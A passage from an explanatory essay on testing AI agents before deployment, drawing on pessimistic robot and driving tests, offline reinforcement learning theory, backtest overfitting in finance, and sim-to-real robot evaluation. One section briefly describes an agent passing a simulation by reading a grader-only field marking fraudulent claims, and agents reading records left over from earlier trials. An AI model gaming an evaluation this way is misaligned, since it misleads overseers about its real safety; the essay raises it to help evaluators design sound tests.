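Weng and colleagues tested a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, which was supposed to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second. They pushed its torso for one second in every two, for up to ten seconds, and counted a fall as a failure. Under one controller, a neural network, the robot withstood sideways pushes of 20 newtons while slowing down at 0.2 metres per second, but fell over under pushes of only 10 newtons. Weng and colleagues note that a controller may respond less stiffly to a small force, and say that such reversals are rare in controllers as good as the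 two they tested.

The neural network controller coped badly with pushes from behind and to the left, especially at low speeds, while the other controller was more vulnerable to pushes from a different direction. A tester who had learned the first controller's weak spots would have been slower to find the second's.

In the vehicle example, a simulated car on a three-lane road can brake or change lanes to avoid the vehicle in front. Weng and colleagues tested the car against five driving strategies for the other vehicle, with 1,000 runs each. The car crashed in 40.7% of runs against a strategy learned by a neural network, and in 16.4% against a scripted one that pulls in front and brakes. By failure rate, the learned strategy was a much harsher test than the scripted one.

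In one scenario, the other vehicle started 10 metres ahead in the next lane, going 15 metres per second faster than the car. Under the learned strategy, the other vehicle cut in and braked too early, and the car stopped safely. Under the scripted strategy, it stayed in its own lane for longer, then cut in at a worse moment and caused a collision. About 7% of the starting conditions were safe only against the learned strategy, while 31.5% were safe only against the scripted one.

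Both examples refute the inference for individual scenarios, but not necessarily for harm rates. Averaged over all starting conditions, the milder driving strategy caused fewer crashes, so the learned strategy was the harder test for a gate that used the overall rate. Such a gate could still produce a false pass if live traffic mostly resembled that 7%. Whether premise 2 holds for a harm rate therefore depends on the mix of live tasks as well as on the agent.

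Weng and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, in which one test is more aggressive than another only if every starting condition in which the robot is safe under the first is also safe under the second. By this definition, the scripted strategy is more aggressive than one that only brakes in front of the car, but neither the scripted strategy nor the learned one is more aggressive than the other. A robot that passes the more aggressive test therefore also passes the milder one, apart from a small error that the tester chooses.

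The drawback is that somebody has to run the milder test to establish the ranking. To check a claim with an allowed error of *ε* and a confidence of 1 − *β*, the tester needs at least

*N* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *ε*)

runs without a failure. An error of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.99% require 9,206 runs. That is nearly as many as the refund shop's 10,000-task representative simulation, so the shop could not use the harsh test as a cheap substitute.

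### The guarantee from offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism has a proven guarantee in one branch of machine learning, offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the offline version, it can't try anything new and has only a fixed set of records, like a developer who must decide on a release without live data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that a program that can experiment should be optimistic about actions it knows little about, because trying them produces the missing data. A program that can't experiment should be pessimistic, because optimism leads it to choose actions that have little support in its records and fail on deployment.

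For example, suppose action A has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 recorded trials, while action B has a true average of 0 and one recorded trial. If the reward on each trial varies with a standard deviation of 1, B will have a higher estimate than A about 31% of the time by chance. If the program subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, which lowers A's by 0.2 and B's by 2, it will choose B only about 1% of the time.

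Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this idea to decisions with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step *h*, it estimates the value of taking action *a* in state *x*, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(*x*, *a*), and picks the action with the highest remaining value. The theorem has one central condition on the penalty. With probability at least 1 − *ξ*, where *ξ* is a small number chosen beforehand,

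|estimated value − true value| ≤ Γₕ(*x*, *a*) for every state, action and step.

Here the "true value" is what the calculation at that step would give if the program knew exactly how the environment worked. When the condition holds, the theorem limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one:

*V*(best) − *V*(learned) ≤ 2 Σₕ E[Γₕ(*x*ₕ, *a*ₕ)].

*V* is the expected total reward from a starting state, and E is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. The learned policy's expected total reward is therefore lower than the best policy's by at most twice the penalties along the best policy's path.

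The one-step version has a short proof, which shows what the penalty has to do. Let *m*(*a*) be the true reward of an action, *e*(*a*) its estimate, *b* the best action and *c* the one the program chooses. Then

*m*(*c*) ≥ *e*(*c*) − Γ(*c*) ≥ *e*(*b*) − Γ(*b*) ≥ *m*(*b*) − 2Γ(*b*).

The first inequality holds because the penalty for *c* is at least as large as the error in the estimate for *c*. The second holds because the program chose *c*, and the third holds because the penalty for *b* is at least as large as the error in the estimate for *b*. If the penalty for *c* is smaller than the error, the first inequality can fail. The program may then have chosen *c* because the estimate for *c* was far too high, and the theorem no longer limits the loss.

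When the penalty is large enough, the final bound contains Γ(*b*) but not Γ(*c*), so bad actions with few records do not loosen it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the benefit as needing good data only on the policy one hopes to match, instead of on every policy. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the problem's size and length.

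The corresponding result for a deployment gate is simple. If *r* is the live harm rate and Γ is now an allowance added to the simulated rate, then

*r* − *s* ≤ Γ and *s* + Γ ≤ *t* together imply *r* ≤ *t*.

Γ is hard to find. Jin and colleagues can calculate their penalty from the records because they assume that the records come from the environment in which the policy will act, which is not true of a simulator's records. In the original refund example, the 95% confidence bound added about 0.05 percentage points to the simulated rate of 0.04%, for a total of about 0.09%, which is still below the live rate of 0.12%.

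The theorem also limits only how far the learned policy can be from the best one. The gate is meant to determine whether a policy is safe enough to release, and even the best policy may do too much harm.

Similarly, a gate that uses a worst-case estimate needs the worst simulator in its set to produce a harm rate at least as high as the live one. Adding more simulators does not help if they all make the same mistake in the agent's favour. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) sets out the formal links between planning for the worst of a set of possible models and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

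Some later work weakens the case for pessimism even within offline learning. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* judges algorithms by their worst-case performance, and *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that this standard is too weak to single out pessimism. In a one-step problem with a fixed number of records per action, algorithms that ignore uncertainty or adjust for it optimistically also come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case result. Pessimistic programs work well in practice, but their success does not directly test the theorem. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that conservative Q-learning, one of the best-performing methods, does not use the high-probability error region that the theoretical algorithm requires.

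Where pessimism is applied can matter more than how much is applied. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained a network to control a simulated two-jointed arm in four positions, each a quarter-turn from the last, and tested it at other angles. The task is the same at every angle, so the pessimistic penalties should be too. When they were, the arm performed almost as well as possible, even with penalties ten times the maximum reward. When the penalties varied misleadingly between angles, performance fell as they grew. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that a mildly pessimistic program can do worse in new situations than an extremely pessimistic one. Their result concerns training, but the refund shop made a similar mistake by putting nearly all of its extra harshness into hostility, which its agent handled well.

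### The conclusion that survives

Passing a pessimistic test is good evidence that an agent is safe if the test's allowance is at least as large as the amount by which the simulation understates that agent's harm. A test can look harsh without meeting this condition, so the developer needs evidence about the size and direction of the simulation's error, for example from comparing simulated and live results for earlier agents.

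Harsher scenarios are still useful alongside a representative simulation. If the shop required both *s*(*D*) ≤ *t* and *s*(*D*′) ≤ *t*, the representative test would block the agent that pays polite fraudsters, and the harsher one would block agents that go wrong only under pressure. Adding the harsher test can cause more false blocks, but it cannot let through an agent that the representative test would have blocked, which can happen if the harsher test replaces the representative one.

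## Backtest overfitting and the choice of the best of many candidates

The argument for harsh tests also assumes that an agent's good score does not come from picking the best of many candidates. Most developers test more than one version of an agent. They reword its instructions, try another model, run the simulation again and keep whichever version did best, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Traders have the same problem with backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data, because a computer can run thousands of them on the same prices. Backtest overfitting means choosing a strategy whose good record comes from trying many strategies on the same data. Finance researchers have calculated how large the effect can be and have records of how chosen strategies did afterwards.

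### How good the best worthless strategy looks

Traders usually judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If the excess returns have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and there are *q* of them a year, the annual ratio is

SR = (*μ*/*σ*)√*q*.

A strategy that beats the safe asset by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

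*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) examines how good the best of *N* worthless strategies would look. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over *y* years is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*y*. With one year of data, the highest measured ratio among the *N* strategies is therefore, on average, as large as the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

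Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one draw is below *x*. All *N* independent draws are below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^*N*. Now take the level *a* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), which one draw in *N* exceeds on average. The largest draw is below *a* with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 1/e when *N* is large. Take a higher level, *a* + *b* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e)). By the same reasoning, the largest draw is below it with probability of about exp(−1/e). Both results fit the Gumbel distribution, a standard description of extremes, in which

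P(largest ≤ *a* + *bx*) ≈ exp(−e^(−*x*)).

The mean of *x* in that distribution is *γ* ≈ 0.577, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected largest draw is therefore about *a* + *γb*, or

E[max] ≈ (1 − *γ*)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e)).

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
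| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

A longer backtest reduces the problem, but slowly. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 even if all of them are worthless. Their formula assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred slight variations on one idea behave like far fewer independent trials, so using the raw count overstates the bias.

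### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio turns this calculation into a test. Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014) designed it in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* to correct for selection and for returns that aren't normally distributed. A researcher calculates it in three steps.

1. Count the trials, *N*, and find the variance *V* of their measured Sharpe ratios.
2. Work out the ratio that the luckiest of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to show, SR₀ = √*V* × E[max], using the formula above.
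3. Compare the chosen strategy's ratio with SR₀, allowing for the amount of data:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*₃SR + (*γ*₄ − 1)SR²/4) ).

Here *T* is the number of returns, *γ*₃ is their skewness and *γ*₄ is their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. The Sharpe ratios in the last step are per period, so an annual ratio based on daily returns has to be divided by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The result is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would have done worse than this one. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.95. For a profitable strategy, occasional large losses increase the denominator, which makes 0.95 harder to reach.

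Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, its daily returns are normally distributed, and the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. If all 100 strategies were worthless, the best would still be expected to reach 2.53 × 0.5, or about 1.27, by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then about 0.70, and the strategy fails. With 10 trials and the same spread, the score would be 0.94, just short of passing. If the researcher had chosen this strategy in advance and tested no others, the score would exceed 0.999.

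Some investors cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half instead of calculating a deduction for each one. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, call this "a serious mistake". They calculate that the right deduction is moderate for the highest ratios and severe for marginal ones. A flat cut is therefore too harsh on the strategies with the strongest evidence and too lenient on those that luck could most easily explain.

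### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another method, from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), estimates the chance that the strategy with the best results on one part of the data ranks below the median of all the candidates on the rest. The paper calls this chance the probability of backtest overfitting.

1. Put the results in a table with one row per day and one column for every strategy tried.
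2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best on them.
4. Rank that strategy on the other half. If its rank is *r* out of *N*, where *N* is the best, calculate *ω* = *r*/(*N* + 1) and *λ* = ln(*ω*/(1 − *ω*)). A negative *λ* means that the winner fell below the median.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks, which for 16 blocks is 12,870 choices. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of them in which *λ* is zero or less.

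If past success did not predict later success, the estimated probability of overfitting would be about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything over 5%. In one of their examples, the winners' Sharpe ratios ranged from 1 to 3 on the half of the data used to choose them, but about 78% were negative on the other half. The estimated probability of overfitting was 74% in that example and 4% for a real investment strategy.

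The usual alternative is to hold back part of the data and test the chosen strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that this does not account for how many strategies the researcher tried. They add that an experienced researcher already knows roughly how markets moved in the held-back years, and may use that knowledge without meaning to. Their own method has weaknesses too. The researcher must include every strategy tried, and because the method compares ranks, a strategy can beat all its rivals in both halves and still lose money.

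### What happened to the chosen strategies

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their results on at least six months of data not used in the backtests. The algorithms came from Quantopian, an online platform for amateurs and professionals that recorded how often its users ran backtests. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of its backtest, as the theory of selection predicts.

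The backtests did contain some useful information. Volatility and the largest fall from a previous peak were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation in data it was not trained on, which is still a weak basis for choosing which strategy to trust with money.

Professional strategies also did much worse after launch. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The median fall in Sharpe ratio from backtest to live use was 73%, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The percentage fall was over 30 points greater for the most complex strategies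 than for the simplest.

According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the three researchers started from about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 unique ones with enough data. Backtests averaged 10.7 years and live records 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. To check whether the 2008–2009 crash explained the worse live results, the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch. The median fall was still 62%.

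Selection could explain all of this. If every variant of a strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, a bank would need to try only about 300 independent variants for the best to reach 1.20 over 10.7 years. But nobody outside the banks knows how many they tried, and live results can fall for other reasons.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 rule-based strategies from ten financial institutions, rescaling their returns to the same volatility. The average return was 4.1% a year in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after. Liu then compared each strategy with others of its type and found that a good backtest was almost useless for predicting which would do better. Good backtests had therefore mostly reflected favourable conditions for the whole type. Returns fell by over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the most favourable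 conditions than for those launched after the least favourable.

A deflated Sharpe ratio does not correct for a backtest run over a favorable period, because such a period improves every candidate's results. The refund shop could make the same mistake by building its simulation from a quiet month's requests. Every version of its agent would then look safer than it was, even one the shop had written once and never changed.

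### AI agents that may remember the answers

Selection is also hard to correct for when information from the future gets into the test, which is called look-ahead leakage. The winner of Quantopian's first contest admitted in the company's forum to searching online for lists of stocks that had done well over the backtest period, so the strategy had a good backtest. It did well for the contest's one month and then performed badly.

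An LLM can bring the same kind of knowledge to a backtest without anyone looking it up, because its training text includes news and price reports from the period. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and compared their results in the second and third quarters of 2021 with those in the second half of 2024. The market rose by a little over 13% in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one.

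The same team asked three LLMs 2,000 questions about past markets, such as a share's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. When the team altered the agents' inputs, including news and prices, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. That result is harder to interpret, since a sensible trader might also ignore some of the changes.

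The fall after 2023 doesn't prove that the agents were remembering, because moving to a later period changes the market as well as what the model could have read (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*). Two periods in which the market rises by the same amount overall can still reward different strategies.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help. But the survey also describes a trading strategy from a model trained only on text published before each test year. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, which suggests that more than half of the apparent skill was real.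 In another experiment, GPT-3.5 produced better returns within its training period when the researchers removed company names from the headlines, because its general impressions of the companies had lowered returns more than its memory had raised them.

Few researchers rule out leakage. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading, 75 of which contained a trading test. In 51 of these, the test period overlapped or may have overlapped the model's training data. Only one of the 51 used any of the controls that Zhang looked for, such as live trading or a model trained only on older text. Zhang used LLMs to classify the papers and a script to check every supporting quotation. The papers came from one curated collection, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

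Corrections for selection were nearly as rare. Seven of the 75 papers (9%) adjusted a result for the number of attempts. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but in 13 of those the trials were only reruns of one strategy with different random seeds. Reruns show how much a strategy's results vary, but they don't show how many other strategies the researchers discarded. Xu and colleagues give the example of FinMem, a trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test period. The developers then ran five repeated trials, which could not undo the effect of that choice.

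### A strategy that sees tomorrow's prices

To test whether statistical corrections would catch a leak, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gave one strategy each stock's return for the following day, the most extreme leak possible. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on data from 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 on held-back data from 2022 to 2025. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible, and it also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting. Holding back data did not help because the held-back data contained the same leak.

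Both corrections compare a result with what luck could produce, but this result came from leaked future prices. Anyone would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 35, as Gencay notes, but a subtler leak could produce a believable 1.5 and pass both corrections too. Gencay changed the simulator so that the LLM proposing strategies could build them only from an approved list of data and operations, none of which used future prices.

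Reducing a score to account for luck also doesn't correct for a faulty agent simulator. Suppose the refund shop's mock order database contains a field, meant for the grader, that marks fraudulent claims. An agent that reads this field will refuse every fraudulent claim in the simulation but may pay many of them in live use. It would pass whether the shop tested it on 10,000 tasks or 10 million, and however few versions the shop had tried. The Anthropic agents that read records left over from earlier trials had a similar advantage.

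With the leak closed, Gencay had GPT-4.1 propose 100 stock-trading strategies and recorded every backtest. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the earlier data, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. But even if every strategy were worthless, the best of the 102 recorded trials would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the held-back data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

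The probability of backtest overfitting for that search was only 1%. Most of the 102 candidates were poor, so the winner stayed near the top even when it barely made money. A developer who compares only bad agents can be misled in the same way, since the safest of 20 unsafe versions will keep its rank on new tasks and still be unsafe. In the search on a second set of investments, by contrast, the estimated probability of overfitting was 80%, and the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

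The corrections may also have blocked good strategies. In five smaller repetitions of the first search, every chosen strategy made a profit on the held-back data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed. Gencay attributes this to too little data. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Picking the best version of an agent

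Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of an agent's prompt, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on 200 tasks. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so if the results are independent, the highest score will average about 94%. A gate that required 93% would pass a given version about 9% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the 20 about 86% of the time.

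In practice the versions would succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so their scores would be correlated and the winner's advantage would be smaller. If the 200 tasks happened to be unusually easy, all the scores would be too high, and counting the versions would not reveal it.

The refund shop's gate is vulnerable in the same way. Under the 95% confidence bound, which allows up to 4 wrong payments in 10,000 tasks, an agent with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% has only about a 3% chance of passing. If the shop tests 20 such versions and submits the one with the fewest wrong payments, that version passes about 45% of the time. The confidence bound is valid for one agent tested once, but the shop is applying it to the best of 20.

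The shop could correct for this by dividing its 5% allowance for error equally among the 20 versions. To pass, each version could then make at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 tasks. This stricter limit prevents most false passes but also blocks good agents. A version with a true harm rate of 0.04% would pass only 9% of the time, compared with 63% under the original rule.

Harsher scenarios do not remove the selection bias. If the 20 versions each have a true success rate of 70% on a harder set of 200 tasks, the best will score about 76%. Luck now adds about 6 points to the best score instead of 4, because results vary more when the success rate is closer to 50%. If a developer sets the pass mark after seeing the best version's score, the pass mark will reflect that luck.

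Tuning the agent against the harsh scenarios makes overfitting worse. Suppose the simulated fraudsters often say that they paid with a relative's card. After watching a few such conversations, the shop tells its agent to send every customer who mentions a relative's card to a human clerk. Wrong payments in the simulation fall sharply, but the agent is no better at handling real fraudsters who tell a different story. The shop could repeat this until its agent passed a very demanding test. Each round would make the result less informative about live use, even though the test would still look just as pessimistic.

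### Logs and sealed tests

Correcting for selection requires a complete count of the attempts. *Machine Learning*, a paper from the investment firm AQR, asks researchers to report the results they discarded. Xu and colleagues want the log of a search to include unsuccessful candidates, revisions made after looking at the results, and decisions about when to stop. The log has to start when the search does, because nobody can reconstruct unrecorded experiments.

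The number of candidates also depends on how the developer chooses. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, each run five times. A developer who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, while one who picks the single best run has chosen among a larger set of up to 60.

Having software keep the log is safer than relying on developers' memory. In Gencay's system, every backtest goes through one program that records it automatically. Automatic recording matters more when an AI agent does the development, because the agent can try dozens of versions before a person sees any result. Gencay suggests that the developer of a coding agent could count how many candidate programs the agent scored on the visible tests, and consider that count when judging its result on hidden tests. Gencay did not try this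 outside finance.

A sealed test set lets the developer keep most of the benefit of searching. The shop can try any number of versions on one set of tasks, choose a winner, freeze it, and run it once on 10,000 tasks that nobody used during development. Because the shop tests only one version on the sealed tasks, it can go back to the rule that allows 4 wrong payments, and an agent with a 0.04% error rate again has a 63% chance of passing.

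Wiecki similarly advised Quantopian's users to hold back the latest six months of data, run the strategy on them once at the end, and discard the idea if it did badly. Bailey and colleagues praise a stricter version, in which two researchers presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. Nobody could have tuned the strategy to those six months, because they had not happened yet. An agent developer can come close to this by generating the sealed tasks only after freezing the agent.

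The test tasks are no longer sealed once the developer uses the results to improve the agent. If the shop reads the failed conversations, rewrites the prompt and runs the same 10,000 tasks again, they have become development tasks. Using new tasks for each attempt fixes this, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that an agent passes by luck. If a shop submits 20 agents in succession, each with a harm rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one passes, even with new tasks every time. One solution is to reduce the allowance for error with each attempt, such as 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

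### Where agents differ from trading strategies

Agent developers have a large advantage over traders because they can generate new tasks. There is only one record of the market from 2017 to 2021, so every strategy tested on it uses the same events. A trader who wants 11 more years of evidence about a strategy may have to wait 11 years. The refund shop can simulate another 10,000 requests and use each only once, though this takes more computing and grading. Traders also generate artificial price histories, but Bailey and colleagues warn that the program producing them can itself be overfitted or leave out important features of the market.

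An agent simulator has that weakness too. If the shop has spent months adapting its agent to fraudsters played by one LLM, the agent may handle new conversations with that LLM well and still pay real fraudsters. The shop could reserve part of the simulator, as well as the tasks, for the final test. For instance, it could use a different LLM to play the customers and get fraud stories from people who have never worked on the agent.

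Agent versions also tend to differ more in quality than the worthless strategies in the theory. Suppose the true success rates of 20 versions average 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the developer tests each on 200 tasks. On average, the winner will score about 89%, which is 3 points above its true rate of about 86%, but it will still be 6 points better than the average version. So the developer gains a lot from trying many versions, as long as they don't also use the winner's development score as the evidence for releasing it.

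## What robot simulators show about worst-case estimates

Robotics engineers can check their simulators more directly than most developers of AI agents. They can run the same controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, on the same task in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the results. Khor and Weng used such comparisons to test whether a worst-case estimate predicts real results better than the average simulated result does. Other researchers have used them to measure a simulator's error and correct for it.

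### Why controllers that work in simulation fail on hardware

Small errors matter most when a robot touches something, because a gripper that arrives slightly late may knock an object away instead of closing on it. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a method for calibrating simulations of a two-armed robot, replays recorded real movements in the simulator. Slight errors in the objects' starting positions can change the timing of contact enough that a movement that succeeded on the robot fails in simulation.

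Friction is another common cause. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, then tested it on tiled stairs with a coefficient of 0.38. Their own controller climbed all 85 steps, while three controllers based on earlier research climbed 18, 24 and 12. The step height was well within the training range, so the slippery tiles are a likely reason for the failures.

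Real motors and sensors also respond late. Wu and colleagues trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, a full cycle for a controller that issues 50 commands a second. *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026) describes the same model of robot trying to catch objects where they land. A standard controller, tuned to its best setting in simulation, largely failed in 100 real trials. Suspected causes include delay and errors in detecting the object, predicting its path and following it, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

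Controllers that use cameras can fail because the simulated scene looks wrong. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that a controller called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated robot arm had its default colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time when the colours matched the real arm. To see whether the controller had the same weakness on a real robot, they covered a real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than a second controller, as it had been in simulation.

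Training can make all these errors worse, because it rewards any movement that works in the simulator, including one that works only because the physics is wrong. Wu and colleagues examined a controller that had done well in training but badly on the robot. On average, the training simulator's measure of how well the robot followed speed commands was off by 0.088 on a normalised scale. A second simulator was off by 0.056. The controller had not been trained in the second simulator, so it could not have adapted to that simulator's mistakes.

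A simulator can also be too harsh by accident, as in the replayed movements that failed only in software. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of Ctrl-World, which predicts what a robot's cameras will see. Ctrl-World matched real results on whether robots followed instructions but underestimated how well they carried out the movements. Adding a pessimistic allowance to that simulator would make its error larger.

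### Ranking controllers and predicting failure rates

A simulator can help a developer choose the best controller and still be useless for a deployment gate, which depends on how often that controller will fail. Suppose three controllers drop 1%, 2% and 3% of objects in simulation, and 11%, 12% and 13% on the robot. The simulator ranks them perfectly, but a gate that applied a 5% limit to the simulated rates would give all three a false pass.

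Li and colleagues designed their set of simulated tasks, SIMPLER, for ranking, and say that it should not replace real tests. They judged it partly by the Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, as they do in the example above. They also introduced a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation:

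MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*(*i*, *j*).

*N* is the number of controllers. *V*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between the real success rates of controllers *i* and *j* if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Suppose three controllers really succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is about 0.01. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is about 0.25. An ordinary rank correlation would be 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake matters far more.

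SIMPLER's evidence came from about 1,500 paired simulated and real trials. Li and colleagues compared two ways of handling appearance. One matched the background, objects and robot to photographs of the real scene, and the other averaged results over widely varied lighting, backgrounds and textures. For six controllers on one robot, matching gave a correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056, while variation gave 0.778 and 0.143. Most of the difference came from drawer tasks. On one of the other two tasks, variation had a slightly higher correlation.

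Like pessimism, wide variation moves a test away from the best estimate of live conditions. It made the ranking less accurate because some controllers were more sensitive than others to unrealistic scenes. Partial realism could do the same. In a test of three controllers on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and drawers but not the robot, and fell to 0.050 when they matched everything. Even with full matching, the gap between real and simulated success rates was 13.6 percentage points. That would be far too large for the refund shop, which will tolerate a harm rate of 0.1%.

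Newer simulators are still better at ranking controllers than at predicting how often they succeed. *SceneRig* (2026) builds a simulated scene from a single image. Its simulated success rates correlated with real ones at 0.92, compared with 0.84 for a rival method. The comparison covered two controllers on five tasks, so part of the correlation may come from predicting which tasks are hard. *R2S-Eval* claims only that its calibrated simulator preserves comparisons between controllers, not that controllers behave the same way in simulation and reality. It used 20 real trials per task. If a controller never fails in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still almost 14%. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that roboticists have not widely adopted simulated benchmarks as reliable substitutes for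 real tests.

Some robotics researchers use simulators as gates. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), a controller must first satisfy every safety constraint on a set of scenarios, then pass a statistical test on random draws from the full range of conditions. If it fails the test, the method adds the failed cases to the scenario set and resumes training. The statistical result covers only the conditions the simulator can produce.

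### Khor and Weng's worst-case estimate

When engineers train a walking robot in simulation, its average reward usually climbs and then fluctuates around a steady level for thousands of rounds, leaving many saved controllers that look about equally good. Khor and Weng say engineers usually try several on the robot and keep one that works. They propose choosing by a worst-case estimate instead.

Their method shifts weight within *q*, the simulated distribution of states, towards those with low rewards until it reaches the limit *k*. When *k* is small, the result has a simple form. Let *m* be the average simulated reward, *v* its variance and *ψ*(*s*) the reward in state *s*. The worst-case weights are

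*ρ*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)[1 − *c*(*ψ*(*s*) − *m*)].

These weights use up *c*²*v* of the limit, so *c* = √(*k*/*v*). The average reward under the new weights is *m* − *cv*, which gives

worst-case reward = *m* − √*k* × (standard deviation of the reward).

The formula holds as long as none of the weights is negative. It lowers the estimate for controllers whose reward varies across states. Suppose controller A earns a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, while controller B earns 0.85 everywhere. A has the higher average, 0.90. With *k* = 0.1, A's worst-case reward is about 0.81 and B's is still 0.85, so B ranks higher.

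Larger values of *k* are severe because the limit allows all the weight to move to the worst 1/(1 + *k*) of states. The estimate can average over only the worst 29% of states when *k* = 2.5, and the worst 14% when *k* = 6.

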